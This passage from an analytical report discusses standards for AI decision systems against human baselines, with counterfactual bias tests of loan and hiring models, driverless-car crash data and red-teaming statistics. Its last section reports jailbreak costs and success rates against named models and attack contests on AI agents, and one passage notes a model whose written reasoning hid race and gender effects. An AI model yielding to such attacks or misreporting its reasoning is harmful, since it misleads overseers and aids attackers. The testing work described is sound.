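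This shows that a demand for ordinary reasons can fail, but it doesn't show that facts about the design would be an adequate replacement. The shop owner couldn't use that formula to contest a refusal. She would learn more if somebody changed the age in her file and ran it again. Günther and Kasirzadeh doubt this kind of explanation, because changing one pixel may reverse the answer for one picture and leave the answer for the next unchanged. They are right about single cases, which is why a tester should use many files. Their argument therefore gives more support to a duty to test opaque systems than to a duty to explain them.

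### Whether machines are opaque in a more dangerous way

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the parity argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are. The second is that, if so, the people who want it to be more transparent are mistaken. Hill challenges only the second premise, because two decision-makers can hide the same amount even when one hides something worse.

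Human thinking, on this view, is opaque but familiar. It evolved slowly, in similar environments, and works much the same way in everyone. AI systems change fast, and developers train them on different data for different purposes. Hill's extreme case comes from writers such as Nick Bostrom, who fear that an AI might turn the universe into paper clips as a strange way of carrying out its instructions, which no human decision-maker would do. A more ordinary worry is that AI will be racist in new ways, and hide it in new ways, while people go on being racist in predictable ones.

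The sentencing study is awkward for the claim that people are uniform, since federal judges gave the same extortionist anything from three years to 20. Hill could reply that all of these were recognisable sentences for extortion, and that lawyers know roughly what sways a judge. In Priest's audit, by contrast, rewording a complaint was sometimes enough to change whether the customer got money, and a bank might never have thought to check for that. (Human complaint handlers may be just as sensitive to wording. Priest's audit had no human comparison.)

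Hill also says there might be no relevant difference between AI and people, and so no extra demand, if there were one kind of AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and long observation had shown it to be as predictable. A bank can therefore reduce the demand by gathering evidence. If it had watched a fixed model handle a million applications, it would have met much of the demand, but it would have to start again, at least partly, when the developer replaced the model. Hill's argument is a reason to test machines more than people, but it doesn't show that a machine with a known and stable error rate has to make fewer errors than a person.

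### A stricter rule for false statements

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) does argue for better conduct, proposing that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Laws against human falsehoods often require proof of intent to deceive, of harm, or of both. Under the proposed standard, if the bank's model told the shop owner that she couldn't appeal when she could, she would need to show only that the statement was false and that current systems should have been able to recognise that risk.

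One of their reasons is that the usual checks on liars don't work well on machines. Intent is hard to establish in software, and a court that penalises the deployer instead is punishing somebody who didn't choose the words. Social disapproval works on people because they care about their reputations, but an AI system needn't care and may not exist for long enough to have one. The deployer can also say that the lie was an accident. A person who wants to lie on a large scale normally needs helpers, any of whom might expose the scheme, but with AI they need only the software and enough money to run it.

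The other reason is that high standards should cost less for machines.

- AI systems may eventually be able to meet a standard that people can't. Even scientists and lawyers who have had long training in careful speech make mistakes in court.
- A developer might build a system that nobody, including the deployer, could get to lie.
- Checking is cheaper. Evaluators can test a system before release and record everything it says afterwards, in case somebody challenges a statement. Doing the same to a person would mean constant surveillance, which Evans and colleagues think society would probably find unacceptable.
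- A limit on what AI systems may say takes away less that people value. People sometimes lie to protect their privacy, and they need free speech to try out new ideas.

The argument about weak checks depends partly on how courts treat organisations. A bank has money and a reputation to protect even if its model doesn't, so the argument would be much weaker if courts made deployers pay for their systems' false statements regardless of intent. The argument about cost holds up better, but it can't justify a standard alone, since under Hand's formula even a cheap precaution must prevent enough harm. Somebody also has to decide what is true, which is easy for the shop owner's right to appeal but hard for a forecast of next year's interest rates. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture whoever decides.

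### Whether privacy protects only people

Günther and Kasirzadeh mention briefly in a footnote that people's right to privacy protects them from intrusive kinds of transparency, and that this might justify a double standard. The right to privacy also affects how much weight the human standard deserves. A bank can't decently record its officers all day or search their private messages for remarks about old people. Some age bias among officers therefore goes undetected, though nobody decided that this amount was acceptable. If a regulator allows a model as much bias as goes undetected in people, it gives the model leeway that exists to protect human privacy.

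Privacy limits the monitoring of machines, because a model's logs include what people told it. The shop owner may have mentioned her debts or her husband's illness. Evans and colleagues suggest automating some or all of the evaluation to protect privacy. A bank can also restrict who reads the logs and how long it keeps them, or avoid the problem by testing the model on invented applicants.

It's less clear whether the model itself could have a claim to privacy. Evans and colleagues say in a footnote that AI systems might eventually be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake, and that their privacy and autonomy would then matter. They expect that society will have to deal with lying by AI systems before then.

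A similar question is whether testers must justify deceiving a model. A staged test usually presents an invented applicant as real. Researchers who do this to loan officers have to justify it, but testers of a model seldom think they owe the model a justification. They would owe one if models had interests that deception could harm. Even if models have no such interests, a developer that tells its models many false things in tests may find it harder to get them to rely on a true statement later, such as a promise that a person will read their complaints. Testers could reduce this risk by using real past files, openly labelling some cases as staged, or keeping certain kinds of promise out of their tests. These concerns affect how to test a model, but they wouldn't entitle it to keep an age penalty private, since applicants would still have an interest in finding it.

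### A rising floor and a shifting baseline

Reed and colleagues, who study how regulators should treat AI agents that act without human approval, suggest starting from human performance. Where there are objective measures, as in the analysis of medical scans, regulators could require AI to match people at first and raise the minimum as the technology improves. Most work has no agreed measure. A doctor's work, for example, is judged by other doctors, who also give evidence about it in court. For such work, they propose that a system should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation, so that the same experts can judge it. They allow for exceptions. Society might accept a diagnostic system slightly worse than the average specialist if specialists were scarce and patients got their diagnosis much sooner.

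Reed and colleagues say that the human standard is known to be socially acceptable, but they support the claim with the Automated Vehicles Act rather than with evidence of what the public wants. They also say that it leaves firms' risk unchanged, because firms already accept that an employee might go rogue. That comparison is doubtful, because they themselves describe AI agents as less predictable than employees, and a model's faults, unlike a rogue employee's, affect every branch.

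Ramakrishnan, also writing in 2026, thinks that human baselines will often fail in court. Some proposals would make developers answer for a model's carelessness as employers answer for that of their staff. This requires deciding when a model was careless, and an obvious method is to compare its error rate with that of competent people. But suppose nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, and a patient it misdiagnoses sues the developer. The doctors' error rate is now largely the model's own, so the model can't fall below the standard they set, however bad it is.

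It is also hard to choose a standard of comparison for general-purpose systems. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that runs a whole house and malfunctions, burning the house down. No human occupation is a sensible comparison. Courts could compare the assistant with other AI systems, but they would have to decide which ones to include, for example whether to count systems with a different design, more computing power or different software around the model. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to decide this, and thinks courts should ask whether the developer took reasonable care, rather than whether the model did.

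Measurement can solve part of the circularity problem. Before a hospital adopts a model, it can have its doctors diagnose a fixed set of cases unaided and keep their answers as a baseline that the model can't later influence. But the baseline will age as diseases and treatments change, and a hospital that tries to renew it in ten years may struggle to find doctors who are used to working without the model.

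Ramakrishnan's proposal needs no baseline. In a negligence case, the injured person normally has to produce evidence that the defendant was careless. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, she could reach a jury by showing that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way. The jury could then find for her without expert evidence, but wouldn't have to. He suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a serious crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. A model that encourages a user to commit suicide meets both definitions. American courts already use similar rules for defective products and for accidents that don't normally happen without negligence. Ramakrishnan wants one for AI because developers know so much more about their models than anyone else does, and because many of the outside experts who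 could testify have worked for developers or depend on them for access.

This would help people injured by behaviour that anyone can recognise as wrong, but it would do little for the shop owner. A refusal for "insufficient cash flow" looks like a model working properly, and the age penalty appears only when somebody compares many runs. To judge faults of that kind, a court still needs measurements and a bar to compare them against.

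### Driverless cars against human drivers

The human baseline has been tested most fully in driving, because crashes are easy to count and people have driven the same streets for decades. Waymo has published figures for more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless taxis in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area up to the end of June 2026. It reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. That implies about 1,026 crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. For crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, Waymo reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95 per cent, which implies about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo. The figures count every crash that involved one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

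The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion from a smaller set of crashes. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts only those serious enough to report to the police, and finds 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The reductions of 82 and 68 per cent don't conflict, since they cover different kinds of crash and different periods, and both show Waymo's cars crashing far less often than the average driver.

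On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company then stopped its freeway rides. Potter adds that it stopped them in every market, and that it had already had to halt them in California once that year.

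The ban is consistent with the crash figures. In early 2026 Waymo described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, so the 82 per cent reduction is poor evidence about freeways. An average can also hide a weakness. A driver with an excellent record who kept driving into roadworks would pass a test based on the average crash rate and fail one based on careful and competent driving. Because Waymo's cars run much the same software, each incident was evidence about the whole fleet, which made it reasonable to restrict all of them before anyone was hurt. The department restricted only freeway driving, so the cars kept working on city streets, where the evidence for their safety was strong.

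### The cost of waiting for a better machine

A high bar can do harm by keeping a safer system out of use. Suppose regulators had demanded a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes before they allowed Waymo's cars on the road. The cars achieved 82 per cent, so they would have failed. If people had driven the 270 million miles that the cars drove, there would have been about 841 more injury crashes.

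Delay could still be worthwhile if it led to a safer car. If a service would drive 100 million miles a year, keeping it off the road for one year would lead to about 310 more injury crashes, at Waymo's reported rates. A car that met the 90 per cent bar would have about 0.3 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the present one, so it would have to drive roughly a billion miles, or ten years of service, to make up for the delay. It would take that long even if the developer would never have made the improvement without the ban. This calculation assumes that people would otherwise have driven all those miles, but some passengers might have taken a train.

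Regulators can avoid much of this problem by setting one standard for allowing a system to operate and another for improving it afterwards. They could allow a system once it is as safe as a careful and competent person, then require its developer to keep up with what the best feasible machine can do. They could also prohibit unsafe uses one at a time, as California did with freeways. This approach resembles the rising minimum that Reed and colleagues propose, except that it would start from a competent person rather than an average one.

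A count of total harm is also less persuasive when the harm moves from one group to another. Suppose 1,000 people who would repay a loan apply to the bank, 900 of them younger and 100 older. Its officers wrongly refuse 10 per cent of each group, or 100 people in all. The model wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the younger applicants and 20 per cent of the older ones, or 45 and 20 people. The total falls from 100 to 65, but the number of older people wrongly refused doubles from 10 to 20. Choosing between the officers and the model therefore means deciding whether wrongly refusing 45 more younger applicants is worse than wrongly refusing 10 more older ones. An overall error rate isn't enough to decide that, so the bar for a lending model has to include a limit for each group as well as one for the total.

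## Testing whether one changed detail changes the decision

A limit on how differently a model may treat older and younger applicants is useful only if somebody can measure the difference. Comparing refusal rates in the bank's records isn't enough, because its older applicants may have different finances from its younger ones. A counterfactual test avoids this problem by running the same file through the model twice with one detail changed. Economists developed a version of this test for human employers, and their difficulties with it explain why it works better on machines.

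### Invented applicants and real employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. They usually sent each employer four, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. They took the first names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped the names that people associated with the wrong race. They assigned the names to résumés at random, so the Black applicants' qualifications were no worse on average.

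Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the 2,435 applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of the 2,435 with Black names. That is about one callback for every ten applications with a white name and one for every 15 with a Black name. A white name raised the callback rate by as much as eight extra years of experience would.

The résumé experiment is strong evidence about employers in general but weak evidence about any one employer. For 83 per cent of the advertisements, no applicant got a callback. Employers favoured the white applicants for 8.4 per cent and the Black applicants for 3.5 per cent. An employer who called Emily but not Lakisha may have been influenced by race, but their résumés also differed, because identical ones would have revealed the experiment.

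Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, tried to identify which firms discriminate by applying to each one many times. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American employers, spacing out up to eight applications per job to avoid suspicion. Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, and graduation dates that implied an age over 40 reduced it by 0.6 points. The researchers concluded that 23 firms discriminated against Black applicants, using a method expected to be wrong about one in 20 of the firms it flags.

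Even then, Kline and colleagues could show only that there was discrimination in at least a fifth of the jobs at those 23 firms, so a rejected applicant would not know whether the job she applied for was one of them. They are unsure whether this evidence alone would win a discrimination case, though it could help a regulator decide which firms to investigate.

Sending more applications to each job would help only up to a point. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020) estimates that a regulator that sent ten applications per job, and wanted to accuse almost nobody wrongly, would detect only 7 to 10 per cent of the jobs where the employer discriminates. Hundreds of applications per job would provide much more evidence, but they would probably overwhelm the employer and stop it from behaving normally.

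### Running the test on a model

If each run starts afresh, a model can read hundreds of versions of a file without detecting the repetition. The bank could test its loan model for age bias as follows.

1. Choose the attribute and decide how the file will reveal it. Age might appear as a number, a date of birth or a graduation year.
2. Collect several hundred realistic files, including some that the bank ought to refuse, and make two versions of each that differ only in that detail.
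3. Decide what size of gap would matter, and work out how many pairs it takes to detect one, before seeing any results.
4. Run both versions of every file. Run one of them again unchanged, to see how often the decision changes by chance.
5. Count the pairs in which the decision differs, keeping a separate count for each direction.
6. Repeat the test with the instructions, documents and approval limits that the bank will really use.

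Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe a similar procedure for recruitment. Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, and they wanted a test cheap enough to repeat whenever a company retrains its system. Language models write résumés with no identity information, then add one detail at a time, such as sex, age or a sign of disability. The set includes unsuitable candidates, so the test can also detect when an added detail moves an unqualified person up the list. If a language model ranks the candidates, they recommend using a different model family to write the résumés, because a model may rank text in its own style higher.

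Their software marks each result as a pass, a fail or something to investigate. In a demonstration with 100 base candidates and nine variants, changes in score stayed within the limits, but some results for the ranking's stability and accuracy were borderline. One of these came from the neutral résumés, so identity could not have caused it. The audit report shows each result against a strict threshold for researchers and a looser, labelled one for executives and lawyers. A company that sees both may be tempted to rely on whichever it passes, so there is good reason to commit to one beforehand.

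### How many cases the test needs

Suppose that the bank approves about half of its applications and wants to detect a three-point gap between ages. By convention, a test should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of that size, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of cases it needs is then roughly

*n* = 7.85 × *V* / *g*²

where *g* is the gap (0.03) and *V* measures how much the results vary for other reasons.

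A yes-or-no decision with an even chance of approval has a variance of 0.25. If the bank compares a group of older applicants with a separate group of younger ones, each group adds that amount to *V*, so *V* is 0.5 and the bank needs about 4,360 applicants in each group. Most of the variation comes from differences in the applicants' finances, which are irrelevant to whether age changes the decision.

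If the bank instead runs each file at both ages, the finances are the same within each pair and cancel out. *V* is then approximately the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ. If 4.5 per cent of files are approved only at the younger age and 1.5 per cent only at the older age, *V* is about 0.06 and the bank needs about 520 pairs. The results would typically look like this.

| | Approved at 61 | Refused at 61 |
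|---|---|---|
| Approved at 35 | 244 | 23 |
| Refused at 35 | 8 | 245 |

The 489 files that got the same answer twice say nothing about the direction of any bias. If age made no difference, the other 31 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 23 to 8 would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. (Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.)

A loan officer would remember the first version, so researchers have to give the two versions to different people, as in the American sentencing study. Differences between those people then add to *V*. The paired test of the model costs $520 in computing, at 50 cents a run.

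The saving from pairing depends on the model being fairly consistent. If its decisions differ in 20 per cent of pairs, mostly by chance, the bank needs about 1,740 pairs. If the model decided every file by coin toss, *V* would return to 0.5 and pairing would save nothing. The bank could reduce the noise by running each version several times and comparing the approval rates, though the extra runs also cost money.

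Showing that a gap is absent takes more care than detecting one. Suppose the bank runs 520 pairs and observes a one-point gap, which is too small to count as a detection. The margin of error is about two points either way, so the true gap could still be slightly more than three. The bank can rule out a three-point gap only when the whole range falls below three points.

A bank that tests many details also needs to expect false alarms. If it tests 30 details separately and none of them matters, one or two will probably look significant anyway. Yashwant and colleagues correct for this. Without that correction, a bank might spend months repairing a fault that doesn't exist.

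### What researchers have found in language models

In an early and influential set of tests in 2023, Tamkin and colleagues gave a language model short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit. They changed the person's race or gender, either by stating it or by implying it through names and pronouns. The model discriminated much less when the instructions said that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision.

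Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that anti-bias instructions often failed once the prompts looked more like real ones. In simple tests with these instructions, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, three leading commercial models of the time recommended interviews at rates that differed by 6 to 9 percentage points between racial groups. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points.

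Small changes had effects that were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it came back when the instructions said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Whenever there was a gap, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but the gap persisted after they removed it. Bertrand and Mullainathan found the opposite racial bias in employers, so an auditor who looked only for that bias would have missed the gap.

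These were 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues tested two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026). The models scored 572 real CVs for 11 jobs, and the researchers built a shortlist of five for each job. They first ran the unchanged CVs seven times. On average, a single run left out about 30 per cent of Luna's usual shortlist and 18 per cent of Sol's. They then added one line to each CV stating a gender, ethnicity, region or name. Neither model showed a statistically significant demographic effect on scores or ranks.

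Ul Haq and colleagues warn that this doesn't rule out bias, because so much random variation could mask a small effect. They also tested JEV, a "decision model" that assigns probabilities to fixed answers and writes no text. JEV's scores barely changed between runs, so the researchers could detect demographic effects as small as a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale. The largest effect they found was 0.37 points. These results don't show that JEV is more biased than the OpenAI models, since the same effects in Luna might have gone unnoticed.

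Consistency doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Another decision model, Laya, gave identical answers every time but was hardly better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. Adding almost any line to a CV lowered its rank, even a line stating that the applicant was male or white. If the researchers had compared only the CVs marked "female" with the unmarked originals, they would have mistaken the effect of adding a line for an effect of sex. A tester should therefore compare two marked versions.

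A model can also treat individuals differently without favouring any group. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model summarised a résumé and another scored the applicant out of ten, with eight different names attached to the same résumé. When the scoring model read the résumé itself, some groups did consistently better. When it read only the summary's closing assessment, those group differences almost disappeared, but swapping one name for another changed whether the applicant reached a pass mark of six in 9 to 10 per cent of comparisons, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when the model read the résumé.

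The names may not be the main cause of this apparently serious injustice to individuals, which also appeared in Priest's audit of consumer complaints. Nghiem and colleagues found that 72 to 88 per cent of the summaries that changed greatly with the name also changed greatly when they reran the model with the same name. Most of these cases were so unstable that almost any disturbance could change the result. A bank can find such cases cheaply by rerunning each file once, without knowing anyone's age or race, and send them to a person.

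### The ratios that New York requires

The best-known law on bias testing for AI, New York City's Local Law 144, uses a different measure. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool each year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The audit compares the rates at which the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75.

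American enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as suspect, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. The law doesn't cover age or lending, so it wouldn't help the shop owner.

An impact ratio measures *disparate impact*, a gap in outcomes between groups that a rule can produce even if it is neutral on its face. The ratio can be low because the men and women who applied had different experience, even if changing an applicant's sex would not change any decision. It can also be 1.0 when changing the sex reverses many decisions, if equal numbers flip in each direction. An employer therefore needs to measure both the impact ratio and how often changing an applicant's sex changes the decision.

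The four-fifths rule is also more lenient than a paired test. The three-point gap that 520 pairs can detect gives a ratio of 0.94. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, large employers replied to 23.0 per cent of Black applicants and 25.1 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.92. Taken together, these employers would have passed the four-fifths rule, even though the applicants were fictitious and their names had been assigned at random. The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment would have failed, with a ratio of 0.67.

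The law has worked poorly so far. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

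Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the law, point out in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) that regulations on AI audits seldom say how to perform one. They propose that auditors work to published criteria, and that a company's own staff usually run the tests while the auditor checks the evidence. They think this keeps the auditor impartial, because people are poor judges of tests they ran themselves. But the auditor then depends on what the company chose to test, so if the city wanted employers to run paired tests, the published criteria would have to require them.

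### Whether age or race is a detail that can be swapped

The shop owner is 61 and has run her shop for 30 years. If a tester changes only her age, to 35, she would have opened the shop at five. To make the file believable, the tester also has to shorten her trading history, which a lender may reasonably care about. The tester therefore has to change more than one detail and decide which others should change with her age.

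Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, argues that paired tests have a much deeper problem when the changed detail is race. They seem to assume that an experimenter could change a person's race and leave the rest of the person alone. In her view, race is a social category made up partly of the things the experimenter wants to hold fixed, such as where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them, so it is unclear what the same person would be like with a different race. Deciding what to hold fixed is partly a moral judgement about which differences may fairly affect a decision, so the test can't establish what counts as discrimination without assuming part of the answer.

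Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a similar argument about sex in machine learning, where researchers often draw diagrams in which sex causes other traits, such as choice of university subject. They argue that some of these traits partly make up what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society, so a researcher can't switch them off as separate effects.

One reply is that a paired test only has to change a signal the decision-maker sees, not anybody's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan say in a footnote that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how a name sounds. They also checked whether employers were responding to social class, and found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who chose it. Kline and Walters add that American courts would probably treat using a distinctive name at any point in hiring as a pretext for discrimination, even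 if the employer used it to guess at an applicant's family background. If a bank's model rejects more applications when the name changes, the bank should stop this, whichever theory of race is correct.

That reply works when the test finds a difference but not when it finds none. A model might ignore names and still penalise career breaks, certain colleges or a writing style more common among women. Kohler-Hausmann can also say that choosing a suitable signal already requires some idea of what race is.

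*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) shows that it matters which details are changed. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills, and asked five older language models to estimate a salary. The female versions had a woman's name, title and pronouns, and also words such as "understanding", while the male versions had words such as "technical". The models' average estimates were 1.0 to 2.8 per cent higher for the male versions.

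Keita and colleagues then separated the two kinds of signal, using 300 résumés and four of the models. When the descriptive words were identical, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. The male-coded words raised the estimate in every case. Where the researchers could detect an effect of name, title and pronouns, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

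More runs can't settle whether the rest of the gap counts as sex discrimination, because that depends on whether "understanding" is a fact about a candidate's abilities or part of how people describe women. But a tester can measure and publish the effects of the name alone, the words alone and both together, so that people who disagree about what sex is can each use the figure they think relevant. The bank can do the same for the shop owner by testing one version that changes only her stated age and another that also shortens her trading history. An experimenter with a limited number of real employers has to choose one version and justify the choice.

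### Accounting for a single decision

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines accountability as a relationship in which people can ask somebody for information about their actions, discuss the answer and impose a penalty. If the shop owner asks why a loan officer refused her, the bank can only pass on what the officer says. If the refusal came from a model, the bank can investigate the refusal itself, provided it has kept her file and the version of the model it used.

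An organisation that uses a model to make decisions should not simply pass on the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed that either had affected the decision.

Suppose instead that the bank runs her file 100 times with her real age, 61, and 100 times with her age changed to 35. The model refuses it 60 times at 61 and 40 times at 35. The 20-point gap is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. At these rates, at least 20 of the 60 refusals at 61 depend on her age, so there is at least a one-in-three chance that her actual refusal did. The chance could be much higher, because the bank can't tell which of the 60 refusals would also have happened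 at 35. A similar test of her cash-flow figures would check the reason the bank gave her.

If cheap tests make ignorance harder to excuse, a bank that uses a model to decide loans can't answer a rejected applicant's complaint of age discrimination by saying that its average gap between age groups is small. It should be able to tell her how often the model rejects her application, whether changing her age alters that rate, and which facts would have led to approval. At 50 cents a run, 200 runs would cost the bank $100. An investigator could almost never get these answers from a loan officer, and nobody blames a bank that relies on loan officers for failing to provide them.

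## Searching for failures under hostile or unusual use

A paired test of age shows how a loan model treats honest applicants, but not what it does when somebody sends forged accounts or tries to make it reveal another customer's records. To learn that, the bank has to red-team the model, which means deliberately trying to make it fail. Repeating a paired test should give roughly the same answer, because the test estimates an average. A red team looks for the worst thing that anyone can get the model to do, and what it finds depends on its time, money and skill.

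The research organisation FAR.AI builds this dependence into its scoring. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Under identical conditions, testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with more money or a better idea might still succeed where FAR.AI's testers failed.

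### How a red team works

Suppose the bank's model reads whatever documents an applicant uploads and can look up customer records. The bank could organise the search as follows.

1. Define the harm precisely enough for two people to agree on whether it has happened. "The model reveals another customer's balance" is a usable definition, and "the model behaves badly" isn't.
2. Choose the testers and fix their budget. Some should have the skills of a likely attacker, and others should know which honest applications are unusual enough to cause trouble, such as accounts in two currencies.
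3. Log every attempt, including those that achieved nothing, with the model's version and settings. Without the unsuccessful attempts, nobody can calculate a failure rate.
4. Score each attempt against the definition, preferably using someone other than the tester who made it.
5. Repair the fault by retraining the model, changing its instructions or removing its access to the records.
6. Retest with the old attempts and with new ones, then rerun the ordinary tests to check that the repaired model still accepts honest applicants.

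Testers who have experienced a harm may recognise it where a security engineer wouldn't. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get harmful behaviour from language models. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The researchers describe the task as emotionally taxing, and one participant asked to stop early. A bank that recruits the people its model is most likely to wrong should also expect to look after them.

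### What a clean result can rule out

Many failures happen without an attacker. An honest shop owner might upload accounts for a nine-month financial year, and the model might mistake them for a full year's and reject her application. Even if the bank tests the model on 10,000 varied, realistic applications and finds no failure of this kind, it can't conclude that the failure rate is zero.

If each run has a chance *p* of failure and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bank can set this equal to 0.05 to find the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance. That value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians treat it as a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. The table applies this bound to a model that handles a million uses a day, with each test run costing 50 cents.

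| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the result still allows | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | $500 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | $5,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | $1.5 million |

A developer that reports "no failures in 10,000 tests" has not ruled out 300 failures a day, though the true number may be far lower, or even zero.

Some published tests are much smaller. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a security benchmark in which an automated attacker made 50 attempts at each of 21 scenarios against a small open model. It succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in seven scenarios and never in three. In those three, 50 attempts are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent, even against the same attacker.

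Repetition also makes rare faults likely to appear. If each attempt has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A fault that appears in 0.1 per cent of attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026 it was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At those rates, 50 independent attempts would have about a 51 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and 95 per cent against the second.

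### Why chosen attacks break the bound

The 3/*n* bound assumes that test cases come from the same mix as cases in real use. That is roughly true of the shop owner's nine-month accounts if the bank has sampled its test files well, but not of inputs from an attacker, who chooses what to send.

If a request can be worded in ten million ways, and 100 of them make the model reveal a customer's balance, a bank that tries 10,000 wordings at random has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who finds one of the 100 can send it every time, so the model may fail on nearly all of his requests. He can also post it online. Against an attacker, the share of wordings that cause a failure matters much less than how hard it is to find one, which is why FAR.AI measures cost.

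*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a public contest in which expert testers made 1.8 million attacks in a month on AI agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000, or about 3 per cent, succeeded. The organisers then used the results to build a benchmark of difficult attacks, and these succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time across all the agents they tested. The 3 per cent figure alone therefore badly understates what an attacker with a good collection of attacks could do.

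Attackers also learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent. This affects the sixth step in the bank's procedure. If the bank retests only with attacks it has already fixed the system against, a clean result shows that those attacks no longer work, but it provides very little evidence about whether the next attack will fail.

### A contest with 464 attackers

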